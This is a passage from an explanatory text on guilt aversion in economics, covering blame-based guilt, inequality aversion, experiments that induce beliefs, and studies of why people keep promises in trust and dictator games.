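Her utility is her material payoff minus θ times his blame. Blame is his belief about her belief about his expectation. She also has to form a belief about his blame, so this kind of guilt involves four levels of belief.

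In the original trust game, the truster can tell from his payoff whether the trustee grabbed, and the two kinds of guilt lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices in the version where sharing has a random payoff for the truster. If the trustee shares, she gets 10, and he gets 12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. He still gets 10 on average when she shares, but when he gets nothing, he can't tell whether she grabbed or he was unlucky.

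Suppose he is certain that she will share, and she knows this. If she grabs, he gets nothing instead of the 10 he expected. One time in six he would have got nothing even if she had shared, so on average she lets him down by five-sixths of 10, or about 8.3. With simple guilt, she shares if this amount times θ exceeds 4, so θ must be above 0.48. The threshold in the original game was 0.4, so chance weakens her guilt only slightly.

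With guilt from blame she grabs however high her θ is, because he puts any loss down to bad luck.

Real trusters are seldom certain, and even a small doubt allows some blame. Suppose q is 0.9, so he expected 9. A trustee who planned to grab would have expected to let him down by five-sixths of 9, or 7.5. If he gets nothing, the probability that she grabbed is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/6) = 0.4

His blame is therefore 0.4 × 7.5 = 3. She always faces this blame if she grabs, but only one time in six if she shares, which averages 0.5. Sharing therefore lowers the blame she expects by 2.5, which is worth giving up 4 only if her θ is above 1.6.

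The next table repeats the calculation for other values of q. It assumes that she knows q, that he knows that she knows it, and that she was sure he would trust her.

| q | Chance she grabbed, if he gets nothing | θ needed to share: simple guilt | θ needed to share: guilt from blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 10.2 |
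| 1 | 0 | 0.48 | (never shares) |

With simple guilt, the more the truster expects, the more readily the trustee shares. With guilt from blame, this is true only up to a point. Beyond that point, the more he trusts her, the less he suspects her, so a very trusting truster is the easiest to cheat.

Blame can also be weaker when there are several suspects. In an example from the 2007 paper, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets the full $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Cleo loses everything either way and never learns who did it. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a θ of 1.5 and Cleo expects both to be honest. With simple guilt, stealing alone would bring $2 but cause 3 in guilt, so neither steals. But if they only fear blame, Cleo can't think each of them is more than 50% likely to be the lone thief, so at least one of them would suffer at most 1.5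 for stealing $2, and that person steals. Both stay honest only if θ is at least 2.

Fear of blame can even stop someone from doing a favour that costs her nothing. In another example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. Ann learns which they are and then decides whether to invest for Bob. If she doesn't invest, he gets $2. If she does, he gets $8 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. Ann gets nothing in any case. Bob expects her always to invest, and he sees only his own payoff.

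If Ann felt simple guilt, she would not invest in bad conditions, so that Bob would get at least $2. But Bob might take the $2 as a sign that conditions were good and that she had deprived him of $8. If so, he would blame her twice as much as if she had invested. If Ann fears only blame, she will therefore invest and leave him with nothing.

### Guilt, altruism and inequality

An altruist wants other people to have more, regardless of what they expected. In most games altruism leads to much the same behaviour as guilt aversion, but the two can differ. Suppose Ann can give Bob either a safe $5 or a gamble with an even chance of $12 or nothing, and has no money of her own at stake. The gamble pays $6 on average, so an altruist who cares about Bob's average payoff chooses it.

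If Bob expects the gamble, however, he expects $6. The gamble leaves him $6 short half the time, or $3 on average, while the safe payment leaves him $1 short. A guilt-averse Ann chooses the safe payment, although it gives him less on average. The 2007 paper uses this example to show that guilt can prevent players from reaching a better monetary outcome.

A dislike of inequality is harder to tell apart from guilt in the trust game, because sharing gives the players equal payoffs and also avoids disappointing the truster. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2024) separated the two motives by doubling the truster's payoffs and leaving the trustee's unchanged. With the payoffs used here, the truster would then get 10 and the trustee 5 if the truster stayed out, and 20 and 10 if the trustee shared.

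The doubling makes a guilt-averse trustee more willing to share, because grabbing now disappoints the truster by up to 20. If the truster is certain that she will share, a θ above 0.2 is enough. But the doubling makes a trustee less willing to share if she loses 0.3 for every unit of difference between her payoff and the truster's. Before it, sharing was worth 10 to her and grabbing 9.8. Now sharing leaves her 10 behind the truster and is worth only 7 to her, while grabbing is still worth 9.8.

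In the experiment, doubling the truster's payoffs reduced the share of trustees who cooperated from 44.1% to 20.3%. The share of trusters who trusted fell from 34.4% to 14.1%. The experiment had 128 participants, according to Stringhi's published version (2026).

The trustees also thought, on average, that trusters had lowered their estimate of the probability of sharing from 0.35 before the doubling to 0.20 after it. But sharing was now worth twice as much to the truster, so by these estimates he expected slightly more money than before. Guilt alone should therefore have increased sharing a little. The experiment is good evidence that a dislike of inequality was the stronger motive in this setting, although some trustees may also have felt guilt.

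### Guilt and shame

Shame is a painful feeling about how one looks to others. Someone who arrives at a formal dinner in shorts may be ashamed without having let anyone down. Simple guilt comes from letting someone down, and can occur when nobody thinks less of the person who feels it. A passenger who leaves a small tip in an unmarked envelope may feel guilty because the driver will be disappointed, even though he won't know the tip was hers.

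Guilt from blame is closer to shame, because it depends on what someone else concludes about a person. But blame concerns how far she meant to let someone down on one occasion, while shame may concern her whole character.

Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2019), in *Guilt aversion in economics and psychology*, estimated θ, people's sensitivity to guilt, from trust and dictator games. They compared it with the same people's scores on TOSCA-3, a standard questionnaire psychologists use to measure proneness to guilt. The two measures correlated well in both games, which suggests that the games identify people whom psychologists would call guilt-prone. The correlation is weaker evidence that these people respond to others' expectations in particular, since someone who felt guilty about breaking a rule might also score highly on both.

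### What people will do and what they ought to do

Someone may share because she has learned that one should repay trust, and would feel bad about breaking this rule whatever the truster expected. In the simplest model of such a person, this feeling lowers the utility of grabbing by a fixed amount c, to 14 − c, so she shares if c is above 4. The truster's q does not appear in the formula. If he trusted her by accident and expected nothing, she would still share, while a trustee with simple guilt would grab.

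Cartwright (2019), in *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games*, proposes an alternative to guilt aversion based on an internalized norm of this kind. The survey concludes that the experiments are consistent with guilt aversion but that the two explanations are difficult to distinguish. One reason is that people who follow a norm often think that others expect them to. If trustees who believe in repaying trust also think that trusters count on it, sharing will go together with high second-order beliefs even if those beliefs don't influence anyone. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to change what a trustee thinks the truster expects without changing the trustee's view of the norm.

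The word "expect" can refer to a forecast or a demand. A father who says he expects rain by ten is making a forecast, but if he says he expects his daughter home by ten, he is telling her what she ought to do, and he may think she will be late. Baumeister and colleagues' phrase about living up to expectations could be read either way, but the simple-guilt formula uses only forecasts.

The two meanings lead to different tips. Suppose everyone in a city agrees that passengers ought to tip 5, but so many passengers are stingy that drivers forecast only 2. With a θ of 2, Tipper gives 2, because that is enough to avoid disappointing the driver. A passenger who wants to do what others think is right gives 5. In another city, everyone may think tipping is a bad custom while drivers still forecast 5, because passengers usually pay it. Tipper would then give 5, and the other passenger would give nothing.

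In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model by d'Adda, Dufwenberg, Passarelli and Tabellini that is closer to the second passenger. People in it want to do what others believe is right, especially when those others agree with each other. The motive resembles guilt, since breaking the norm disappoints someone. But the disappointment is about how people should behave, and the survey's framework for psychological games covers only beliefs about how they will behave. A social norm can involve both, since people often predict that others will do what they should.

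### Why a guilt-averse person may never feel guilty

A trustee who shares to avoid guilt doesn't feel any, because the truster gets what he expected. Similarly, Tipper feels no guilt whenever she tips what the driver expects. Both act as they do because they anticipate the guilt they would feel if they gave less.

Suppose the truster is certain that the trustee will share, and the trustee knows this. If the trustee's θ is 0.1, she grabs and suffers 1 unit of guilt. If it is 0.39, she still grabs, but suffers 3.9. If it is 0.41, she shares and feels no guilt. The trustees who felt guiltiest would therefore be those who almost shared, while the most guilt-averse would report no guilt. This makes asking participants after an experiment how guilty they feel a poor way to find out whose choices guilt had influenced.

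Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that economists find it natural to study an emotion that changes behaviour without being felt, whereas psychologists mostly study the effects of guilt that people do feel. The simple-guilt formula treats guilt only as something to avoid, so it leaves out that someone who feels guilty may apologise or try to repair the damage.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume only that the trustee chooses as if to maximize her average utility, given her guesses about what the truster expects. The formula isn't meant to describe exactly how she feels afterwards, because if she grabs, she may never learn how much he had expected or how far she let him down.

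## Whether others' expectations cause generosity

Simple guilt implies that if Tipper comes to think the driver expects more, and nothing else changes, this causes her to give more. Finding that people who give more also think others expect more of them doesn't establish this, because generous people may think so for reasons unrelated to guilt. Experimenters have been trying to separate the two possibilities for more than two decades, and their results depend a good deal on their methods.

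### Guessing the other player's guess

Dufwenberg and Gneezy ran the first experiment on this question, a lost wallet game, and described it in *Measuring Beliefs in an Experimental Lost Wallet Game* (2000). Owners chose larger rewards if they thought finders expected more. Their working paper, *Efficiency, Reciprocity, and Expectations in an Experimental Game* (1996), contains the full procedure and the raw data.

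Sixty pairs of students at Tilburg University played once, without learning who their partners were. Each owner had 20 guilders to divide, about $12 at the time, and wrote down how much the finder would get if he gave up his own sum. The experimenters then asked the finders to guess the average reward, and the owners to guess the average of those guesses, counting only finders who had given up their money. Each owner started the guessing task with 5 guilders and lost one cent for every cent of error.

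The correlation between owners' gifts and their guesses was 0.33. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together along a straight line, 0 means they show no such tendency, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. When Dufwenberg and Gneezy used ranks instead of amounts, they got 0.36, which would arise by chance about one time in 200 if gifts and guesses were unrelated.

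The raw data show the size of the effect more clearly. The 26 owners who gave at least half the money thought finders expected 8.6 guilders on average, while the 13 who gave nothing thought finders expected 6.6. If every owner had felt simple guilt with a θ above 1 and been sure of her guess, each would have given exactly what she thought finders expected, but only 16 of the 60 did so, while 27 gave less and 17 gave more. An owner who was unsure might have given more than her average guess to reduce the risk of falling short of what finders expected, but guilt clearly wasn't the owners' only motive.

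### When the choice drives the belief

In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described the false consensus effect, people's tendency to think that others believe and act as they do themselves. It could produce the Tilburg result without any guilt:

1. An owner gives 10 because she thinks an even split is fair.
2. She takes her choice to be typical, so she thinks other owners give about 10 too.
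3. She assumes that finders see things the same way and expect about 10.
4. When the experimenter asks what finders expect, she answers 10.

An owner who keeps everything reasons the same way and makes a low guess. Neither owner cares what the finder expected, so both have a θ of 0, yet the one who gives more also makes the higher guess. Asking for guesses before the choice would not solve the problem, because people have some idea of how generous they will be.

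Dhami and colleagues call this way of thinking evidential reasoning, because people treat their own action as evidence of what like-minded people will do. It can be reasonable, since an owner who knows nothing else about the other students in the room can at least go by their own action. Charness and Dufwenberg mentioned the problem in their own 2006 report of their experiment on promises.

The same pattern can arise when a motive other than guilt changes behaviour. In Stringhi's experiment, a dislike of inequality probably reduced sharing, and second-order beliefs fell too. Anyone who looked only at beliefs and choices could have mistaken this for an effect of guilt.

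Estimates of the size of the bias differ. *Measuring the willingness to pay to avoid guilt* (Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, 2010) found, in a large representative sample of the Dutch population, that people looked twice as willing to pay to avoid guilt when the analysis relied on stated beliefs as when it allowed for a link between preferences and beliefs. Bellemare and Sebald found little bias, if any. They estimated a range for guilt sensitivity from choices alone, and the estimate based on stated beliefs fell inside it. But their method also gave some implausibly high estimates of guilt, so a biased estimate might have fallen inside the range too.

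### Showing dictators the recipient's guess

A more direct solution, the induced-beliefs method, is to tell givers what recipients expect. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, asked recipients what they expected and showed each answer to the person who was about to decide. A dictator's generosity can't have influenced a stranger's stated expectation, so any correlation between the expectation and the gift would be hard to attribute to false consensus.

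The first of their three experiments was a dictator game at the Stockholm School of Economics, with 84 pairs. Recipients guessed how much of 120 Swedish kronor (about $15) dictators would give on average, and the closest guess won 100 kronor. An experimenter put each guess in an envelope with six 20-kronor notes. A dictator opened the envelope, read the guess, went behind a screen and left as many notes as she liked. Nobody, including the experimenters, could tell how much each dictator had left.

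Ellingsen and colleagues did not reveal that a dictator would see each recipient's guess until the guesses were in. If recipients had known, and had thought dictators were prone to guilt, they would have had a reason to exaggerate. A recipient who expected 20 might have written 60 in the hope of getting it. The researchers also told dictators that recipients had guessed without knowing a dictator would see the number.

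The other two experiments were trust games at the University of Bergen. In one, the truster could send 50 Norwegian kroner, which grew to 250, and the trustee decided how much to return. The other was the version in which sharing gives the truster a random payoff. In both, the trustee saw the truster's guess before choosing, and the truster had not known that the trustee would see it.

| Game | Pairs | What people expected, on average | What happened, on average | Correlation between guess and choice | p |
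|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | 32% of the money | 24% of the money | −0.075 | 0.497 |
| Trust game, chosen return | 88 | 41% returned | 43% returned | 0.085 | 0.434 |
| Trust game, random payoff | 44 | 43% of trustees share | 61% shared | −0.071 | 0.646 |

The p in the last column is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero. None of the three results is close to statistical significance. Leaving out unusual cases in the dictator game made little difference. Without the 29 dictators who gave nothing, for example, the correlation was −0.026.

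Ellingsen and colleagues also checked for anchoring, people's tendency to shift their choices towards any number they have just seen, because it could have produced a positive correlation without guilt. In a control version, dictators instead saw a recipient's guess about a randomly drawn amount. These guesses had no detectable effect on gifts either.

The third game allows a close comparison with self-reported beliefs, because Charness and Dufwenberg used the same game. In their comparable treatment, trustees who shared thought that trusters put the chance of sharing at 54.2% on average, and trustees who grabbed thought they put it at 39.6%. In Bergen, where trustees saw the truster's actual guess, the average guess was 41.6% for those who shared and 45.7% for those who grabbed, so the gap disappeared or, if anything, slightly reversed.

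These samples are too small to rule out a weak effect. By a standard calculation, the dictator result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.28 to 0.14, and the two trust game results with ranges of −0.13 to 0.29 and −0.36 to 0.23. All three ranges exclude the 0.33 that Dufwenberg and Gneezy measured, but their estimate is just as imprecise, with a range of 0.08 to 0.54. Because that range overlaps the other three, the two sets of results conflict less sharply than the measured correlations alone suggest.

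The working paper concluded that guilt aversion appeared unimportant in these experiments. The version published in 2010 makes the milder claim that guilt aversion is smaller than economists had thought. It attributes "a substantial fraction" of the correlation in other studies to consensus effects, as quoted in *Surprising Gifts* (Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner, 2015), which leaves part of the rest to be explained by guilt.

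### Suspicion and anonymity

The experimenters didn't lie to participants, but they withheld important information from recipients. Khalmetski and colleagues think this may have weakened the experimenters' control. A dictator who learns of the omission may suspect that the experimenters are hiding something from her too, and pay less attention to the number in the envelope.

Ellingsen and colleagues defended the procedure against the charge of deception. According to Dhami and colleagues, nobody complained in the exit interviews after learning that the other player had seen their guesses. This is some evidence that the people who guessed didn't mind, but little evidence about whether the dictators had been suspicious.

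Khalmetski and colleagues tried to remove the suspicion with a dictator game in two parts. Recipients made their guesses in the first part, in which no dictator saw them. In the second part everybody got new partners, and each recipient decided openly whether to let the new dictator's choice depend on the guess. Recipients got €2.50 for agreeing, and 88 of 90 did. Dictators now knew nothing about the situation that recipients didn't know too. Even so, the correlation between guesses and gifts was only 0.054 (p = 0.619), so suspicion is unlikely to be the main reason for Ellingsen's result. (The method still involves some concealment, since recipients didn't know in the first part that they would face this choice later.)

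Another objection is that people may feel little guilt when they act anonymously. But simple guilt doesn't depend on being identified, so the passenger who leaves a small tip in an unmarked envelope can still feel it.

Anonymity did not rule out guilt from blame, even though this kind of guilt depends on what the recipient concludes. Recipients in Stockholm read the dictators' instructions after making their guesses, so they knew that some dictator had seen their guess and could blame that person without knowing who it was. The objection about anonymity works only if guilt requires some sort of relationship. Baumeister and his fellow psychologists did describe guilt as typical of relationships, and Ellingsen and colleagues considered the dictator game "quite extreme", which is why they added the trust games.

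What the recipient knows seems to affect giving. In another experiment by Khalmetski and colleagues, 127 dictators divided €10 after seeing the recipient's guess. They gave €1.68 on average if the recipient was going to learn that they had seen it, and €1.01 if not. The correlation between guesses and gifts was 0.149 in the first group and 0.020 in the second. In a follow-up, 63 dictators each made both decisions, and the correlations were 0.211 and 0.043. Expectations may therefore affect giving more when the recipient knows that the giver is aware of them, but none of these correlations is statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

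### One dictator, nineteen expectations

Even if dictators fully trust what they are told about the recipient's expectation, an experiment that shows each dictator only one expectation can miss its effect. Suppose Ann gives 50 cents more for every extra euro the recipient expects, and Bob gives 50 cents less. Both respond to expectations, but an experimenter who saw one choice from each of many people, half like Ann and half like Bob, would find no correlation between expectations and giving.

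To find out whether this happens, Khalmetski and colleagues asked 191 dictators in a Frankfurt classroom how much they would give for each expectation the recipient might have. Each dictator had €14 and filled in 19 amounts, for expectations in steps of 50 cents up to €9, with a single entry for anything higher. The amount listed for the recipient's actual guess became the gift. The experiment otherwise closely followed the Stockholm one, and the overall results were similar. Dictators gave 23% of the money, recipients had expected 34%, and the correlation between actual guesses and the resulting gifts was −0.017.

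The individual schedules were far from flat. The table below also includes the 88 dictators whose recipients had agreed to pass on their guesses, because these dictators filled in the same kind of schedule.

| As the recipient's expectation rises, the dictator | 191 dictators in the classroom | 88 dictators whose recipients agreed |
|---|---|---|
| gives more | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| gives less | 16.2% | 14.8% |
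| changes the gift without a clear trend | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| never changes the gift | 22.5% | 28.4% |

The first two rows count only trends that were statistically significant within one person's 19 choices. Dictators who filled in their schedules at random would seldom have produced such trends. In 10,000 random samples that Khalmetski and colleagues drew from the classroom data, an average of 3.7% of dictators had a significant trend, and the highest share in any sample was 9.4%, compared with the actual figure of 53.9%. Khalmetski and colleagues propose that people who gave less as expectations rose may have enjoyed exceeding a low expectation.

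They conclude that opposite reactions hide the effect of expectations in the overall figures. Their own numbers suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the classroom, dictators with a rising trend added 58 cents on average for each extra euro the recipient expected, and those with a falling trend took off 53 cents. If everyone else is counted as flat, one more euro of expectation would change the average gift by

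0.377 × 0.58 − 0.162 × 0.53 ≈ 0.13

or about 13 cents. The same calculation for the other experiment gives 11 cents. The two groups don't cancel out, because more people give more than give less.

An effect this small is easy to miss when each dictator faces a single recipient. When Khalmetski and colleagues rematched the same dictators and recipients by computer in 10,000 other ways, the correlation averaged 0.10, compared with −0.017 in the original matching. An experiment with 84 pairs would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 85% of the time. Ellingsen's dictator result is therefore to be expected even if raising expectations makes people slightly more generous on average.

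The classroom experiment also supports Ellingsen and colleagues on false consensus. Before the dictators learned the recipient's guess, they estimated what recipients expected on average. This estimate had a correlation of 0.438 with the gift they had chosen for that level of expectation. The correlation disappeared when an actual recipient's guess replaced the estimate, with the same dictators and schedules. Guilt could account for only a small part of the 0.438, because the average gift changed little with expectations.

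Giving in a dictator game may also be a special case. Dhami and colleagues used schedules and induced beliefs in a public goods game, in which two players each decide how much to put into a common pot that benefits both. Overall, players contributed more when the other player expected more. Among players whose contributions showed a significant trend with expectations, guilt aversion was the stronger motive for 95%, and 5% mainly wanted to exceed expectations. The overall result also held in a version that compared different people instead of each person's own choices.

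This is the clearest positive finding from induced beliefs, but partners' false consensus could also explain it, a problem the dictator game avoids. If people expect others to act as they do, a partner who expects a large contribution probably plans to make one. A player who likes to match her partner's contribution would then contribute more when her partner expects more, even if she felt no guilt.

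The amount of money involved may also affect how sensitive people are to guilt. Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2017), in *Heterogeneous guilt sensitivities and incentive effects*, estimated each person's sensitivity at several levels of stakes and found that it varied widely between people. For 60% of them, sensitivity depended on the stakes. In that group, average sensitivity was above zero at every level but fell as the sums grew. Experiments with small sums may therefore find stronger guilt than they would with larger sums.

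### How the method affects the answer

Separate studies used different games, sums and countries as well as different methods, so it is hard to tell from them how much the method alone matters. Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2017), in *A note on testing guilt aversion*, compared all three methods in two experiments. They asked some people what they thought the other player expected, showed others the real expectation, and had others state what they would do for each possible expectation.

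Self-reports and schedules gave similar results, but showing people the other player's real expectation gave different ones, especially when that expectation was low. When it was zero, people who saw it were between 43 and 65 percentage points more likely to choose the kind action than people in the other two conditions. This weakens the relation between expectations and gifts, and may help to explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no such relation.

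Agreement between two of the methods does not show that they are right. False consensus inflates the correlation in self-reports. Schedules may inflate it too, because a dictator who sees 19 blanks on a page may think her answers ought to vary. Khalmetski and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much, since their overall results matched those from Stockholm, where dictators made a single choice. Showing people the real expectation may also affect their giving in other ways, such as by making them pity a stranger who has written down a zero. Nobody has yet established which method comes closest to how people behave when they form their own view of what someone expects.

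A complete lack of correlation in self-reports would be hard to reconcile with guilt aversion, but a positive correlation can't establish what caused what. Disclosing a single guess can establish a cause, provided people believe the guess and the sample is large enough to detect a small average effect. Unlike a single guess, a schedule can distinguish a population that ignores expectations from one whose members react to them in opposite ways, but it measures how people respond when someone has drawn their attention to every possible expectation.

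With both disclosed guesses and schedules, a recipient's guess may tell the dictator what people usually give or what counts as acceptable, as well as what he expects. A dictator who gives more after seeing a high guess might therefore be following a custom she has just learned about. *Guilt, Inequity, and Gender in a Dictator Game* (Battigalli, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2024) varied endowments as well as beliefs to separate guilt from altruism and a dislike of inequality, but a custom is harder to separate from an expectation. Khalmetski and colleagues reply that conformity can't easily explain why some dictators gave less as the guess rose. That is a fair answer for the 16% who did so in the classroom, but it doesn't apply to the 38% who gave more.

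## Why people keep promises

Promises are another way to study expectations, because a promise usually raises the other person's expectations. Suppose the trustee in the trust game can write to the truster before he decides, and she tells him that she will share. Her message does not change the material payoffs, so it should have no effect if both players care only about money. In experiments, however, such messages often make people trust and share more. Economists have two main explanations.

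According to the expectation account, people keep promises because of guilt aversion. A promise raises the truster's expectations, and the trustee knows this, so acting selfishly would let the truster down more than it would have without the promise. According to the commitment account, people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects of them.

Suppose the trustee has a θ of 0.8, and her promise raises the truster's q from 0.3 to 0.8. The guilt she would feel if she grabbed rises from 2.4 to 6.4, which is more than the extra 4 she would get by grabbing, so on the expectation account she keeps her promise. On the commitment account, breaking the promise lowers her utility by a fixed amount c, whatever q is, just as breaking the norm of repaying trust does.

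She may also have both motives. After a promise, she then shares if

θ · 10q + c > 4

If θ is 0.3, c is 2 and q is 0.8, neither motive would be enough alone, but together they add up to 4.4.

A promise normally changes both what the promiser has said and what the recipient expects. To tell whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they would feel guilty about disappointing the recipient, an experimenter has to change one of these factors and keep the other fixed.

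| What changes | Expectation account | Commitment account |
|---|---|---|
| He expects more, but her promise is the same | She shares more often | No change |
| She has made a promise, but he expects no more than before | No change | She shares more often |

### Messages in a hidden-action game

Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) tested the expectation account with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The experiment used the trust game in which sharing gives the truster a random payoff, so he can't always tell what the trustee did. The game represents a partnership in which one person can't observe how hard the other works, a problem economists call hidden action.

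In some sessions, each trustee could write the truster a message in her own words. One wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word", where "In" meant trusting and "Roll" meant sharing, and then chose not to share. Trustees chose before they knew whether the truster had trusted them. The experimenters then asked trusters to guess what proportion of trustees had shared, and asked trustees to guess the average answer given by the trusters who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points earned $5.

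| Who could send a message | Payoff to each without trust | Trusters who trusted | Trustees who shared | Pairs in which both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Trustee | $5 | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Truster | $5 | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| Nobody | $7 | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| Trustee | $7 | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Each row covers between 42 and 49 pairs. Messages from trustees increased trust and sharing, even when staying out paid $7, which made trusting less attractive. Messages from trusters had no significant effect.

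Of the 48 trustees who promised to share, 79% did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who sent some other message or none. Trustees also thought trusters expected more sharing when messages were possible. In the versions where staying out paid $5, their average guess of what trusters expected rose from 46% to 64%. In all five versions of the experiment, trustees who shared made higher guesses than those who grabbed.

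A dislike of inequality can't explain the effect of messages, because a message doesn't change who gets what. Reciprocity seems to predict the opposite effect. A truster who believes the promise expects to gain by trusting, so his trust is less kind and the promiser has less kindness to return.

The results fit both the expectation account and the commitment account. Because of false consensus, trustees who meant to keep their word could have thought that trusters expected them to. Trustees also chose whether to promise, and generous people may be more likely both to promise and to share.

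Charness and Dufwenberg argued against the idea that people keep promises because they have a fixed dislike of lying. Such a dislike can't explain why people share when they have promised nothing, and it doesn't fit well with poker, where players deceive each other without guilt because nobody expects honesty. They also compared trustees who had made the same guess about trusters' expectations. Those who could send messages were no more likely to share than those who could only receive them. But if trustees base their guesses on their own choices, this comparison could hide an effect of promising, since a trustee who has decided to keep her word will also make a high guess.

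Some of their figures fit the expectation account poorly. Trustees who made a promise shared 46 percentage points more often than the others, but their guesses were only 8 points higher. The gap in beliefs may have been larger, because trustees were asked about trusters in general and not about the one who had read their message. When trusters sent messages, trustees' average guess was about 58% instead of 46%, but sharing was no higher. With so few pairs, that could be chance.

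Bracht and Regner (2011), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, studied the role of personality in the same game. Participants completed questionnaires on guilt and shame a week before the experiment. Those who tend to feel bad about their misdeeds were more likely to share, even after controlling for their promises and second-order beliefs. This suggests that guilt matters, but the two accounts differ on what causes it.

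### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the person who makes a promise from the person who receives it. His experiment, in Jena, had 192 students, who played eight rounds with a new partner each time. A round went as follows:

1. Two students exchange short messages without knowing which of them will make the decision. Most promise to share.
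2. A random draw makes one of them the dictator. She can take €14 and leave the other nothing, or take €10 and give him a five-in-six chance of €12.
3. In half the pairs, a recipient from another pair replaces the original one. The dictator learns of the switch and can read her new recipient's earlier messages. The recipient doesn't know whether a switch has taken place.
4. The dictator chooses, the recipient guesses her choice, and she guesses his guess.

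Recipients can't tell whether they have a new partner, so those who received a promise should expect the same amount either way. The expectation account therefore predicts that dictators will share just as often when someone else made the promise as when they made it themselves. The commitment account predicts that they will share more often when they made it themselves.

In the table, second-order beliefs range from 0 (the dictator thought the recipient was certain she would grab) to 1 (she thought he was certain she would share).

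| Did the dictator promise? | Her recipient | Second-order belief | Dictators who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Received her promise | 0.80 | 73% |
| Yes | New, with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| Yes | New, with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| No | Original partner | 0.60 | 52% |
| No | New, with a promise from someone else | 0.70 | 54% |
| No | New, with no promise | 0.58 | 56% |

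Dictators who faced the person they had made a promise to shared 73% of the time. Dictators who had made a promise but were then paired with someone who had received a promise from another person shared 54% of the time, although they thought their new partner expected them to share almost as much. The difference in sharing is statistically significant, unlike the difference in beliefs. Something about having made the promise to this particular person must have mattered.

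Vanberg also found that dictators thought new recipients who had received a promise expected more, but did not share with them more often. This is weaker evidence against the expectation account, because only 90 decisions involved a new recipient without a promise, and a promise raised second-order beliefs by about 0.14, equivalent to €1.40 of expected money. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the data are compatible with a promise changing the sharing rate by anywhere from about −11 to +13 percentage points.

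### Changing expectations without changing the promise

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, instead kept the promise the same and changed the expectation, using a trust game with 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The trustee could send a message, and the truster then decided whether to trust her or take $2 for each of them. If he trusted her, both learned which of two random devices would determine whether she could give him anything. She had a five-in-six chance of being able to with the reliable device and a one-in-six chance with the unreliable one.

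If the trustee was able to give, she could keep $14 or give up between $1 and $4, and the truster got three times what she gave up. If he was sure she would give him the full $12 when she could, he expected $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The trustee stated in advance what she would give under each device if she was able to. She sent her message before anyone knew which device they would get, so her promise was the same for both.

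Trustees who had promised gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. The next table compares this difference with the change in what trustees thought trusters expected. The increases in gifts come from a regression that compares choices made by the same person.

| Trustee's message | Expected by the truster, in her view: reliable device | Unreliable device | Increase in gift with the reliable device | Increase per extra dollar expected |
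|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | $7.18 | $1.28 | $0.59 | 10 cents |
| Other talk | $5.91 | $0.87 | $0.30 | 6 cents |
| No message | $5.88 | $0.96 | $0.26 | 5 cents |

This is good evidence that expectations affect people who have made a promise, but it also shows that expectations are not their main motive. With the unreliable device, promisers gave $6.48 even though they thought trusters expected just $1.28. Someone who only wanted to avoid simple guilt would have given little more than $1.28. Altruism probably explains part of the gap, since trustees who made no promise gave about $4.50 on average, and a dislike of breaking one's word could explain much of the rest.

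Ederer and Stremitzer mention another possible reading in a footnote. A truster may expect the trustee to keep her promise if she can, and she may feel guilty about disappointing him, however little money he was counting on. The device hardly changes that expectation, so the experiment would underestimate how much expectations matter. On the other hand, asking each person to decide for both devices may have prompted some to answer differently for each. Ederer and Stremitzer reply that Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer found similar results in an experiment that compared different people.

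### Whether expectations need a promise behind them

The increases for trustees who had not promised were not statistically significant. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore proposed a theory of conditional guilt aversion, in which people respond to others' expectations only if they have made a promise, perhaps because they feel responsible for having created those expectations. The theory would explain why expectations had no detectable effect in Stockholm and Bergen, where nobody had promised anything.

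It could also explain Vanberg's main result without assuming that people dislike breaking their word. Dictators would have been sensitive to the expectations of a partner they had made a promise to, but not to those of a new partner. To establish that commitment is a separate motive, Ederer and Stremitzer suggest varying whether people promise while keeping expectations at zero.

The evidence does not fully support the strict form of the theory. The estimates for trustees who had not promised are small but positive. The estimate for promisors is significantly higher than the estimate for people who sent no message, but not significantly higher than the estimate for people who sent other messages. People also chose whether to promise, so those who did may already have been more sensitive to expectations. And the Frankfurt dictators, who had promised nothing, responded by about 13 cents per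 euro on average, no less than the promisors in Los Angeles.

Ederer and Stremitzer also estimated how many people have this kind of guilt by comparing what the same person gave with and without a promise. Among 104 participants who promised in some rounds and not in others, slightly more than half showed some sensitivity to guilt. But a dislike of breaking one's word would also raise gifts after a promise, and the estimates would wrongly include that effect as guilt about expectations.

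### Varying both

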